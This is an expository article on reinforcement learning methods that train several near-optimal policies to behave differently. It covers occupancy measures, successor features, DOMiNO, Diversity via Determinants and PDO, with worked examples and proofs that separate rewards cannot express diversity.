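# Training sets of policies to differ while each stays near-optimal

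## Occupancies, successor features and near-optimal sets of policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its policy is the rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each situation. Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for the single policy that collects the most reward. A smaller body of work looks for several policies at once that each do nearly as well as the best and behave as differently from one another as possible.

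In a small example task, an agent can travel from a start to a goal by a left, middle or right route, with rewards of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7. An ordinary algorithm, given enough training, goes left every time. This maximizes reward, but the agent has learned no alternative if the left route closes, even though the middle route gives only 5% less reward.

One reason to train a set of policies is this kind of adaptation. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, a paper from DeepMind, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) altered an environment after training, ran every policy in the set a few times, and kept the one that performed best. Another reason is to give engineers a choice. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) had in mind robot engineers who rarely know beforehand which reward will produce the walk they want.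 These engineers train, look at the result, change the reward and train again. A varied set would give them several gaits to choose from at each attempt.

Diversity is sometimes used only to train one good policy. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a leader policy and several followers that explore to gather experience for it. Each follower must stay within a fixed distance of the leader, because experience gathered too far away is of little use to the leader. An extra reward keeps the followers from clustering.

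The last motive is doubt about the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that variety is the rational response to such doubt. Suppose exactly one of three actions earns a reward, and each is equally likely to be the one. With a single try, the chance of success is 1/3 whatever the agent does. If the agent can draw two actions from its policy and keep the better one, a policy that always picks the same action still succeeds 1/3 of the time, while one that gives each action probability 1/3 succeeds 5/9 of the time, the highest rate any policy can achieve. It is harder to say whether variety helps when the reward is wrong in a way nobody anticipated.

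### Return as a product of occupancy and reward

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

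A policy's return can be average or discounted. The average return is the long-run reward per step. The discounted return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the reward at step t has weight (1−γ)γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less, and the factor (1−γ) makes the weights add up to one.

Apply the same weights to visits instead of rewards, and the result is the occupancy measure d, the share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

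- average: d(s,a) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over the first T steps;
- discounted: d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps from t = 0.

Under either definition, the entries of d are non-negative and sum to one, but the two definitions can give quite different values for the same behaviour. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent visits only at the first step has a discounted occupancy of 0.1 and an average occupancy of zero. When Zahavy and colleagues tried discounting in their 2021 experiments, the start of each run had too much weight, and the policies differed less over the rest of the run.

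Return is linear in the occupancy. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of r(s,a) times the probability of being in that pair at step t. Multiply by the weight for step t, add up over the steps, and then swap the order of the two sums. The sum over time now contains only weights and probabilities, which is the definition of d(s,a), and what remains is

return = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) = d·r.

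*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) states this as a well-known result for both kinds of return, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) writes out the discounted case line by line.

The occupancy determines a policy's return under any reward. It also determines the policy in every state the agent visits, because the probability of an action there is d(s,a) divided by the total occupancy of that state. Not every list of shares is a valid occupancy, since the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. These balance conditions are linear equations, and the occupancies that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Return is linear in the occupancy, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, though perhaps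 at other points too. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, so an ordinary reward never requires an agent to randomize.

### Successor features

In a task of realistic size d has far too many entries to write down. Researchers therefore describe each state-action pair by a short vector of numbers, its features φ(s,a). For a simulated walking figure these might be the positions and velocities of its joints. The successor features ψ of a policy are the average of φ under its occupancy:

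ψ = Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a).

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced successor features for a different purpose, reusing old knowledge when the reward changes. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. The value of a policy is then ψ·w, so an agent that has learned ψ once can evaluate the same policy on a new task with new weights. Their version starts from a particular state and action and leaves the discounted sum unscaled. It generalizes Dayan's older successor representation, which predicts how often each state will come up in future. Work on varied sets of policies mostly needs one vector per policy. The DOMiNO paper uses the broader name "expected features" and keeps "successor features" for the discounted case.

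Suppose φ is a "one-hot" vector with one entry for every state-action pair, where the current pair's entry is 1 and all others are 0. The average of the entry for (s,a) is then the share of time the agent spends at that pair, so ψ = d. (If the entries stand for states only, ψ is the state occupancy.) With coarser features, ψ only summarizes the occupancy, so policies with different occupancies can have the same ψ. For example, if torso height is the only feature, a walk and a hop with the same average torso height have identical successor features.

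### Maximizing diversity above a floor on return

With these definitions the general problem takes one line. Find policies π₁, …, πₙ that

maximize Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to dᵢ·r ≥ αv* for every i.

Here r is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, and v* is the highest return that any policy attains. Zahavy and colleagues stated the problem in this form in 2021 and kept it for DOMiNO, and Milosevic and Scherf give the same form as the common pattern of several recent methods. The diversity function takes the whole set of policies as its argument and need not decompose into a score for each member, which is why separate fixed rewards cannot replace it. Most versions compute it from the distances or correlations between successor features.

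The optimality ratio, α, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, only policies with the best possible return qualify. At α = 0, every policy qualifies if rewards are never negative, so the task reward no longer constrains the search. Lowering α can add policies to the search region but never removes any, so the maximum attainable diversity cannot fall.

α also depends on where the reward has its zero, which is easy to overlook. Add 2 to the payment for every route in the small task. The routes keep their order and the gaps between them, but the returns are now 3.0, 2.95 and 2.7, the floor at α = 0.9 is 2.7, and the right route qualifies where it did not before. With negative returns the formula breaks down altogether: if the best return is −10, the floor is −9 and nothing reaches it. A ratio of 0.9 is therefore not the same demand in two different tasks.

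GX-Chen and colleagues object to adding a bonus for variety to the reward because it can rank a varied policy with a low reward above a less varied one with a high reward. A floor on return only partly answers this objection. It rules out poor policies however novel they are, but above the floor the objective ignores return and will accept the full permitted loss for a slight increase in distance.

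A task with this kind of floor on return is a constrained Markov decision process. The usual training method multiplies the extrinsic reward by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds the result to the diversity reward. The weight rises while the policy's return is below the floor and falls once it is above, so nobody has to choose the balance between the two rewards in advance.

### The three routes, worked through

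Suppose each run of the small task is one trip with one decision, and the features are a one-hot encoding of the route chosen. A policy is then a vector of three probabilities (left, middle, right), and that vector is also its successor features. The possible policies form a triangle whose corners are the three policies that always take the same route.

The best return is 1.0, so with α = 0.9 a policy (x, y, z) qualifies if x + 0.95y + 0.7z ≥ 0.9. Since the probabilities sum to one, this simplifies to y + 6z ≤ 2. The line y + 6z = 2 cuts the right-route corner off the triangle, leaving a four-sided region. Two of its corners are pure left, (1, 0, 0), and pure middle, (0, 1, 0). The other two are (0, 0.8, 0.2), which has the highest allowed probability of the right route when it is mixed only with the middle route, and (2/3, 0, 1/3), which has the highest when it is mixed only with the left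 route.

We now want the two policies that are as far apart as possible. Squared distance is a convex function, so its maximum over a flat-sided region lies at corners, and there are only six pairs to check. Pure left and pure middle are the farthest apart, with a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2. The next farthest pair is pure left and (0, 0.8, 0.2), at 1.68.

Hold those two fixed and add a third policy, placed so that its distance to the nearer of them is as large as possible. Split the region down the line where x = y. On the left-hand half the nearer policy is pure left, and by the same convexity argument only the corners of that half matter. They are:

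- (1, 0, 0), at squared distance 0;
- (2/3, 0, 1/3), at 2/9;
- (1/2, 1/2, 0), at 1/2;
- (4/11, 4/11, 3/11), at (7/11)² + (4/11)² + (3/11)² = 74/121, or about 0.61.

The other half shares the last two corners and contains nothing better, so the third policy is the mixture (4/11, 4/11, 3/11). Its return is (4 + 3.8 + 2.1)/11 = 0.9, the lowest allowed.

The same calculation for other values of α shows what the ratio buys.

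| α | Third policy (left, middle, right) | Squared distance from each of the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | (5/11, 5/11, 1/11) | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | (4/11, 4/11, 3/11) | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | (2/11, 2/11, 7/11) | 1.11 |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

The method returns the three separate routes only once α has fallen to 0.7, although most people would name them if asked for three different ways to reach the goal. At α = 0.9, always taking the right route, the only clearly different option left, is not allowed, so the third policy chooses between routes at random. On average, it repeats one of the first two policies on eight trips out of eleven and takes the right route on the other three. Those three trips earn 0.7 each, well under the floor, but the policy is allowed because the floor applies to its average.

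A policy that chooses between left and middle by a fair coin toss is at a squared distance of 1/2 from both pure policies, so it counts as a new behaviour under this measure, even though every trip it makes is identical to a trip by one of them. The distance between successor features compares averages, and mixing existing trips can produce a new average.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) studied this gap in general in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Scoring the average occupancy gives the same result as scoring each run and averaging the scores when the objective or constraint is linear, as ordinary returns and the floor are. The two results can differ for curved objectives, among which they list the discovery of diverse skills.

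The states visited in a single run may not match the policy's occupancy, even if the run is infinitely long. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) gives an example in which the agent picks one of two branches at the start and stays there forever. If the policy picks at random, its occupancy is spread over both branches, but each run visits only one.

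Whether this is a defect depends on the use. An engineer choosing among gaits wants policies that differ from one another on every run, so a policy that picks a known gait at random is worthless to them. Such a policy may work well for exploration, where the agent gathers experience over many runs anyway. Forbidding random policies would not solve the problem in the small task, because only two deterministic routes meet the floor at α = 0.9 and a third policy would have to duplicate one of them.

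## Why separate rewards cannot ask policies to differ

The simplest way to train several policies is to give each its own reward and run an ordinary algorithm on each. No choice of rewards makes the sum of their returns measure how much the policies differ. An example with two policies and two behaviours is enough to prove this.

Call the behaviours A and B. In the small task they could be always going left and always going middle. A designer who wants variety, and does not mind which policy does which, prefers the pairs (A, B) and (B, A) to the pairs (A, A) and (B, B). Suppose some sum of separate scores, u₁ for policy 1 and u₂ for policy 2, ranks the pairs this way. Then:

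- (A, B) beats (A, A), so u₁(A) + u₂(B) > u₁(A) + u₂(A), which gives u₂(B) > u₂(A);
- (B, A) beats (B, B), so u₁(B) + u₂(A) > u₁(B) + u₂(B), which gives u₂(A) > u₂(B).

To differ from policy 1, policy 2 should do B when policy 1 does A, and A when policy 1 does B. These requirements contradict each other because policy 2's reward, u₂, depends on policy 2 alone.

The proof assumes nothing about u₁ and u₂, so it also covers scores other than returns, such as ones that penalize risk, favour randomness or depend on the whole history of a run. It still holds if we replace the sum with the smaller of the two scores, or with any other rule under which the combined score never falls when one policy's own score rises.

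A shared team score can favour variety if it uses more than one number about each policy. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies agents that divide their effort among several tasks, and finds that whether a team gains from having different members depends on the curvature of the rules for combining their efforts. Suppose each agent has one unit of effort, each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team earns the sum over tasks. Two agents then earn 1 if they both work on the same task and 2 if they work on different ones. If efforts on the same task add up instead, and the team earns only the score of its best task, two identical agents can do as well as any other pair.

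### Known limits for a single policy

Earlier work found goals that no ordinary reward can express, but it considered one policy at a time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer who lists the acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. The reward must be Markov, meaning it cannot depend on anything before the current step. They proved that some lists have no such reward.

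Abel and colleagues' closest example to the two-policy proof has one agent, two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. A policy is optimal only if it takes an optimal action in every state it reaches, so a reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states. The two unacceptable policies, which use the same action in both states, are then optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew random lists of policies in small environments, and found that a suitable reward existed less often when the listed policies differed more.

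The two states in this example correspond to the two policies in the proof, but a reward with memory could fix the problem for a single agent by rewarding it whenever its action differs from its previous one. Memory does not help two policies that run separately, because the history of one run contains no information about the other.

In another of their examples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, two policies differ only in what they do in a state neither ever reaches, so no reward can give one a higher return than the other. This limit doesn't matter when searching for variety, because the two policies have the same occupancy and an observer could never tell them apart.

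Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test by requiring the reward to rank all policies as the designer would. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. They proved that when a designer starts with several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the originals. Maximizing one return while keeping another above a threshold does not meet this condition, except in degenerate cases.

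The floor on return is an obstacle of its own, even with one policy and a fixed diversity reward. Suppose the diversity reward in the small task is 1 for the right route and 0 for the others, and the floor is 0.9. The best allowed policy goes left two times in three and otherwise goes right. A single reward could instead combine the two goals by adding μ times the task reward to the diversity reward. The left route is then worth μ and the right route 1 + 0.7μ, so the best policy always goes left if μ is above 10/3 and always goes right if μ is below 10/3. At exactly 10/3, every mixture of the two is equally good, including always going right, which falls below the floor, so no fixed weight singles out the correct mixture. Zahavy and colleagues made the general point in their 2021 paper on successor features, as a reason to adjust the weight during training.

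The two-policy proof also applies to more expressive ways of stating a goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them, including rewards with memory and formulas of temporal logic, and defines each as a way of ranking single policies. A ranking for policy 2 cannot put A above B and also B above A, whichever formalism the designer uses. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can always characterize a list of acceptable deterministic policies, even where one reward cannot. But these rewards still test each policy by itself, so two copies of the same acceptable policy both pass.

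### The cross term

The algebra of the squared distance between successor features gives another view of the same obstacle:

‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² = ‖ψ₁‖² + ‖ψ₂‖² − 2ψ₁·ψ₂.

Separate scores could supply ‖ψ₁‖² and ‖ψ₂‖², since each involves only one policy. The cross term −2ψ₁·ψ₂ multiplies one policy's features by the other's, and no sum of separate scores contains such a product.

There is a simple check for this. Take any score S for pairs of policies and compute

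S(A, B) + S(B, A) − S(A, A) − S(B, B).

If S is a sum of separate scores, then u₁(A), u₁(B), u₂(A) and u₂(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero. If S is the squared distance, the result is 2‖ψ_A − ψ_B‖², which is positive whenever the two behaviours have different successor features. For the left and middle behaviours, it is 4.

### Rewarding agents for being in different places

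Both agents can be trained as one system by running them side by side and rewarding them at each step with the squared distance between their current features, ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖². This is an ordinary Markov reward for the combined system, but it does not measure the distance between the policies.

In the small task, where each run is one decision, this reward is 2 if the agents take different routes and 0 if they take the same one. When they choose independently, its expected value is

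E‖φ₁ − φ₂‖² = ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² + Var₁ + Var₂,

where Var₁ = E‖φ₁ − ψ₁‖² is the variance of policy 1's features around their average, and Var₂ is the same for policy 2. To derive this, write φ₁ − φ₂ as (ψ₁ − ψ₂) + (φ₁ − ψ₁) − (φ₂ − ψ₂) and expand the square. The products of different brackets average to zero.

So the agents earn reward for being unpredictable as well as for being different. Two identical policies that each choose between left and middle with equal probability have a squared distance of 0, but each has a variance of 1/2, so they score 1. A policy that always goes left and one that goes left 80% of the time and middle 20% have a squared distance of 0.08, but they score only 0.4 because their variances total 0.32.

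Even the highest score does not determine how far apart two policies are. Always left and always middle score 2, and so do always left and the mixture (0, 0.8, 0.2), because the two policies in each pair never take the same route. The squared distance is 2 for the first pair and 1.68 for the second.

Timing also matters in longer runs. Two agents might each walk back and forth between two rooms. If they are out of step, they are never in the same room and collect the full reward at every step. If they are in step, they collect nothing. Either way, each spends half its time in each room, so their occupancies are identical. Letting the agents see each other makes the problem worse, because one can choose a room at random while the other goes to whichever is empty. They then always differ, but their records over many runs are the same.

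Running two independent copies of each policy removes the variances. In the small task, the expected value of (φ₁ − φ₂)·(φ₁′ − φ₂′), where the primes mark the second copies, is exactly ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖², because the randomness in separate copies averages out. This is a sound way to estimate the distance from samples, but it is still a joint score because it needs runs of both policies.

### Fixed rewards for a known set

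A designer who already has a varied set in mind can often write fixed rewards that produce it. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, make the similar geometric point that every corner of the polytope of state occupancies is optimal for some reward. In the small task, suppose policy 1 gets a reward of 1 for going left, policy 2 gets a reward of 1 for going middle, and the task reward is ignored. Ordinary training will then find the pair (left, middle).

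| Policy 1, policy 2 | Squared distance | Sum of the fixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| left, middle | 2 | 2 |
| left, left | 0 | 1 |
| middle, middle | 0 | 1 |
| middle, left | 2 | 0 |

The same pair is best in both columns, but the columns have little else in common. The swapped pair is just as varied as the best pair, but the fixed rewards rank it below two identical policies. The designer also had to know the answer before writing the rewards, even though people run these methods to find that answer.

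Even with this knowledge, separate rewards cannot produce some sets. At α = 0.9 the third policy in the small task was the mixture (4/11, 4/11, 3/11), which lies partway along an edge of the allowed region. Return under a fixed reward is linear in the occupancy, so if the mixture maximizes it, every other point on that edge does too, and the reward cannot single out the mixture. More generally, Zahavy and colleagues prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some curved functions of the occupancy, every optimal policy is random, which is never true of a fixed reward.

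### Rewards that depend on the other policies

Separate rewards can make the policies differ if the algorithm keeps recomputing the rewards. While policy 2 stays fixed, the cross term −2ψ₁·ψ₂ is the average of −2φ·ψ₂ under policy 1. So −2φ·ψ₂ is an ordinary reward for policy 1, and it is lowest for the features that are most common under policy 2.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) uses the general version of this idea for goals that are nonlinear in the occupancy. Its algorithm uses the gradient of the goal at the current occupancy as a reward, called a policy-dependent pseudo-reward. The direction that most improves the return under this reward also most improves the goal. The reward is correct only at the current policy, so the algorithm must recompute it after each update. DOMiNO uses a gradient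 in this way to train its policies.

This is consistent with the proof because the reward for policy 2 now depends on what policy 1 does, whereas u₂ did not. The goal is still the set-level objective, which the rewards at any one moment do not specify.

Treating a temporary reward as the goal can keep policies from ever becoming different. Suppose both policies always go left, and each receives the reward −2φ·ψ computed from the other. Left is worth −2 to both and middle is worth 0, so if both retrain fully, both switch to middle. The rewards then reverse and both switch back. This cycle can repeat forever. Training one policy at a time avoids the problem. Zahavy and colleagues did this in 2021, computing each new policy's reward from the finished policies.

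Milosevic and Scherf point out that methods which improve the current policy in small steps can use this kind of changing reward directly. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from each state onwards, cannot use it without modification, because the equation it relies on does not describe the best policy for a nonlinear goal.

### Maximizing and minimizing the same distance

With the other policy fixed, squared distance is a convex function of a policy's occupancy, so a mixture of two occupancies never scores higher than the same mixture of their scores. As in the small task, the maximum is at a corner, but a method that only takes small uphill steps may stop at a corner with a lower score.

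Suppose policy 2 stays fixed at 60% left and 40% middle, while policy 1 goes left with probability p and otherwise middle. The squared distance between them is 2(p − 0.6)². If policy 1 starts at p = 0.7, small steps that increase the distance take it to p = 1, where the squared distance is 0.32 and no small change increases it. The largest squared distance is 0.72, at p = 0, but to get there in small steps, policy 1 would have to pass through p = 0.6, where it is identical to policy 2. If policy 2 were also training, it would move towards the middle route and the pair would reach the maximum squared distance of 2. In larger problems, with more policies and constraints, training the policies together is not guaranteed to reach the maximum.

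Imitation learning minimizes the same distance, with an expert's successor features in place of ψ₂. The distance is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and steps that reduce the distance cannot get trapped in this way. Zahavy and colleagues give an algorithm for such problems that recomputes the reward each round from the average occupancy so far. After K rounds, the average occupancy of its policies is within an error of order 1/√K of the best. Averaging does not help with diversity, because the average of a policy that always chooses left and one that always chooses middle just picks between the two at random.

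The same paper identifies two well-known algorithms that optimize the same function in opposite directions. The function is the average divergence between each policy's state occupancy and the set's average occupancy. DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") maximizes it to find distinct skills, while GAIL, an imitation method, minimizes it for a set of two policies, the agent's and a fixed expert's.

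Eysenbach and colleagues show that maximization in methods like DIAYN places skills at corners of the polytope, and that only a limited number of distinct skills can be optimal. Asking for more produces duplicates, even when the existing skills miss some corners that would be optimal for other rewards.

Researchers differ on how much the curvature matters in practice. Zahavy and colleagues warned in 2021 that discrimination methods such as DIAYN can settle on a less varied set than the best one, but added that the local maxima may be nearly as good, as often happens in training neural networks. Milosevic and Scherf argue more strongly that a nonlinear goal does not fundamentally change the problem. When a neural network represents the policy, even ordinary return is not a concave function of the network's parameters, so standard methods already settle for local optima. In a five-by-five grid,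 they looked for the two most distinct policies whose mixture stayed close to a given policy, and a method adapted to the geometry of occupancies found a nearly optimal pair. Their argument is convincing for large networks, but in a small environment, an algorithm that works with occupancies directly is guaranteed to reach a global optimum only for imitation, not for diversity.

With more than two policies, DOMiNO measures each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. The maximum may then lie away from the corners, which is why the third policy in the small task came out as a mixture. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity objectives are not convex problems, but they use an algorithm designed for convex problems and rely on experiments to show that it works.

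## Diversity via Determinants: measuring a population by its volume

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) introduced Diversity via Determinants (DvD) in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, two years before DOMiNO. DvD scores a whole population of policies with a single determinant. It was a response to novelty search, an older family of methods that updates one policy at a time and adds the policy's average distance from the others to its return. Under novelty search, policies can swap behaviours endlessly, and the average distance can be high even when several policies are copies of one another.

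### From actions to a determinant

DvD describes each policy by its actions. The algorithm draws 20 states at random from those the population visited in the previous iteration. For each policy, it joins the actions the policy would take in those states into a vector x, the policy's behavioural embedding. For a robot with six motors, x has 120 entries.

A kernel, which is a function that measures similarity, then compares the embeddings in pairs. DvD uses the squared-exponential kernel,

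k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2l²),

which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale l sets how fast it falls. For M policies, the similarities fill an M×M matrix K with ones on its diagonal, and the diversity of the population is det K. With two policies this is 1 − k². With three, whose similarities are a, b and c, it is 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. The determinant always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if any two embeddings coincide.

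The kernel represents each policy as an arrow of length 1, and the similarity of two policies is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The determinant is the square of the volume of the slanted box whose edges are these arrows. If two arrows point in the same direction, the box is flat, so its volume and the determinant are zero.

Parker-Holder and colleagues took the idea from determinantal point processes, which are random rules for picking subsets. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025), which applies them to generated outputs, gives the definition: the probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of its part of the similarity matrix. Near-duplicates therefore rarely come out together. DvD drops the random picking and maximizes

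Σ returnᵢ + λ det K.

There is no floor on return here.

### Volume against average distance

Place four policies on a line and set l = 1/3.

| Positions | Total pairwise distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 3.33 | 0.18 |

The total distance, and so the average, favours the first population, which contains only two behaviours. The determinant favours the second.

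Parker-Holder and colleagues give a similar example with five optimal policies at the points (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The distances between all pairs of points sum to 19.3. Replacing the middle policy with a second copy of a corner policy removes a behaviour from the population, but it raises the sum to 20.5, whereas the determinant drops to zero.

These examples show a problem with averaging distances, not with using distances in general. DOMiNO uses the distance to the nearest neighbour, which, like the determinant, is zero for a copied policy. But the determinant cannot distinguish a population with one duplicated member from one whose members are all identical, because it is zero for both.

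It also depends heavily on l. For the evenly spaced policies, it falls from 0.18 to about 0.00001 if l rises to 1, and rises to almost exactly 1 if l falls to 0.1. Neither setting would help much in distinguishing good arrangements from slightly better ones.

### A guarantee for exact ties

Parker-Holder and colleagues prove a result for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If such a task has at least M distinct optimal policies, and every suboptimal policy falls short of the best return by more than some gap Δ, then for some λ above zero, only a population of M distinct optimal policies maximizes their objective.

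Any λ between 0 and Δ works. Replacing an optimal policy with a worse one lowers the return by more than Δ and raises the determinant term by at most λ, because the determinant cannot rise by more than 1. So every member of the best population is optimal, and the determinant is positive only if no two members are the same.

The proof uses only the facts that the determinant lies between 0 and 1 and that it is zero exactly when two members coincide. The distance between the two closest members, capped at 1, has both properties. The theorem is therefore an argument against average distance, but it gives no reason to prefer a determinant to the distance between the two closest members.

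The theorem's conditions are also narrow. The required gap in return rules out stochastic policies, because a policy that takes the best action 99.9% of the time can have a return just below the best. The theorem also doesn't cover near-optimal variety. In the three-route task, where only the left route is optimal, the gap to the middle route is 0.05. If λ is below 0.05, two policies that both go left have a total return of 2, while a left and a middle policy score at most 1.95 + λ, which is less than 2. A λ small enough for the proof would therefore rule out the near-optimal variety that a floor on return allows.

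Two policies are "distinct" in the theorem if they differ in any state, even one that neither reaches. M policies that behave identically can therefore satisfy the theorem if they differ in states they never reach.

### The gradient and the choice of λ

The determinant gives almost no push to policies that are nearly alike. For two policies a small distance d apart it is about d²/l², so its slope shrinks to zero as they meet. Larger populations are worse off. If three policies all have similarity 1 − ε, the determinant is 3ε² − 2ε³, which has no term in ε. (An appendix to the DvD paper states that the determinant of three nearby policies is proportional to the sum of their squared distances. This holds for two policies, but for three the terms cancel.)

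The logarithm of the determinant avoids this problem because its slope for two nearby policies is about 2/d, so the push grows as they approach each other. In general, the gradient of log det K with respect to K is the inverse matrix K⁻¹, and the chain rule then gives the gradients with respect to the embeddings and the policies' parameters. The lemma in the DvD paper has a minus sign in front of K⁻¹, which would pull policies together. The sign should be plus. For two policies, the off-diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are −k/(1 − k²), so the score rises when their similarity k falls.

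Embeddings made of actions consist of outputs from the policy's own neural network, so software can differentiate the diversity term directly, with no diversity reward and no extra runs. DvD-TD3, which builds on the learning algorithm TD3, works this way. The other version, DvD-ES, uses evolution strategies, which add random noise to a policy's parameters and move them towards the noise that scored well. It perturbs all M policies together, computes one determinant for each perturbed group, and gives that number to every member alongside its own return.

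During training, DvD uses Thompson sampling to choose between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5. It counts how often each value led to a higher return. Before each round, it draws a random success rate for each value from a distribution based on these counts, and uses the value with the higher draw. This usually selects a value with a good record, but occasionally selects one with few trials. Since success means a higher return, DvD promotes diversity only when that seems to help find a better policy.

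### The experiments of 2020

In the first test, a wall stood between a point agent and its goal, and the reward grew as the agent neared the goal. An agent that heads straight for the goal gets stuck at a return of about −800, but going around the wall lowers the reward at first. With populations of five, DvD-ES got around the wall in all ten runs, each with a different random seed. Plain evolution strategies and a novelty-search method failed to get past it.

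In the second test, two simulated bodies, Cheetah and Ant, could earn reward by running either forwards or backwards. With a population of three, DvD learned both directions on both bodies. Plain evolution strategies learned only to run backwards on Cheetah and learned nothing on Ant. Raising the population to five made DvD do worse on Cheetah, which still had only two directions to learn. This may be partly because the determinant penalizes extra members for settling on a direction that another member already uses.

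Parker-Holder and colleagues also tried six kernels on three tasks, with five seeds each. Most changes made little difference. The largest drop was on Swimmer, where the median fell from 355 with the default squared-exponential kernel to 247 with the rational quadratic. The linear kernel did about as well as the default on all three tasks. Fixing λ at 0.5 gave good results, but adapting it did better in every environment they tried.

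The best-known result is on Humanoid, a simulated body that earns about 5,000 points just for standing still. Each method trained for a million steps with each of seven random seeds.

| Method | Median return of the best agent |
|---|---|
| DvD-TD3, five policies | 6,091 |
| Five policies without the determinant | 5,654 |
| One policy | 5,727 |

The middle row is the important control because it shows that having five policies did not help by itself. The differences from DvD were only just significant at the 5% level (Welch's t = 2.35 and 2.29, with seven seeds). As far as Parker-Holder and colleagues knew, no earlier algorithm had exceeded 6,000 on this task in a million steps, though that record is now of historical interest. The test measured only the best agent, so it showed that the determinant improved exploration, but not that the five final policies moved differently.

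*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) later measured diversity on a different version of Humanoid, using the distance between the policies' joint torques. Four DvD policies had a moderate diversity of 0.40 and an average return of 4,498, moderately below the 5,299 reached by a standard algorithm with no diversity term. One version of Fu and colleagues' own method had a higher diversity, 0.71, but a lower return, 3,763.

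Too much difference between policies can also hurt exploration. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* uses a leader policy that has to reweight its followers' experience to match its own behaviour. On a robot-hand task, the effective sample size of the reweighted data was only about 2% of the nominal size when the followers' distance from the leader was not limited, and between 76% and 94% when it was. DvD-TD3 also pools its policies' experience but does not reweight it in this way, so these figures do not directly apply to it.

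Training every member jointly also takes a lot of memory. Fu and colleagues could not run DvD on two 11-player football scenarios, or with ten policies, in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They favour training one policy at a time, and prove that if joint training finds M policies at least δ apart, training one at a time with a required distance of δ/2 can reach at least the same total return. By the triangle inequality, each finished policy can be less than δ/2 from at most one of the M jointly trained policies, so it rules out at most one of them for later steps. The proof assumes that each step finds its true optimum.

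### Phasic Diversity Optimization

Thompson sampling assumes that each value of λ has a fixed chance of success. In *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Piao and colleagues (2024) object that this chance changes as the policies learn, and that a bad λ can do lasting damage before the algorithm abandons it. They also doubt that a good balance between return and diversity always exists.

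The PDO method removes λ by separating the two goals. One phase trains each policy only for return and stores the results in an archive. The other phase takes the best M policies from the archive, trains copies of them only to increase the determinant, and measures the copies' returns. A changed copy enters the archive only if it beats the policy it would replace or fills an empty place. The diversity phase can therefore increase the determinant aggressively, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

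PDO periodically overwrites its worst policy with one from the archive, so the population can contain exact copies. Two identical policies make the determinant zero and leave K without an inverse. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace K with βK + (1 − β)I, where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. This leaves the diagonal at 1 and multiplies every other similarity by β, so two copies have similarity β and the determinant stays positive. Only noise in training can separate exact copies, because the squared-exponential kernel has zero slope at distance zero and so the new matrix does not push them apart.

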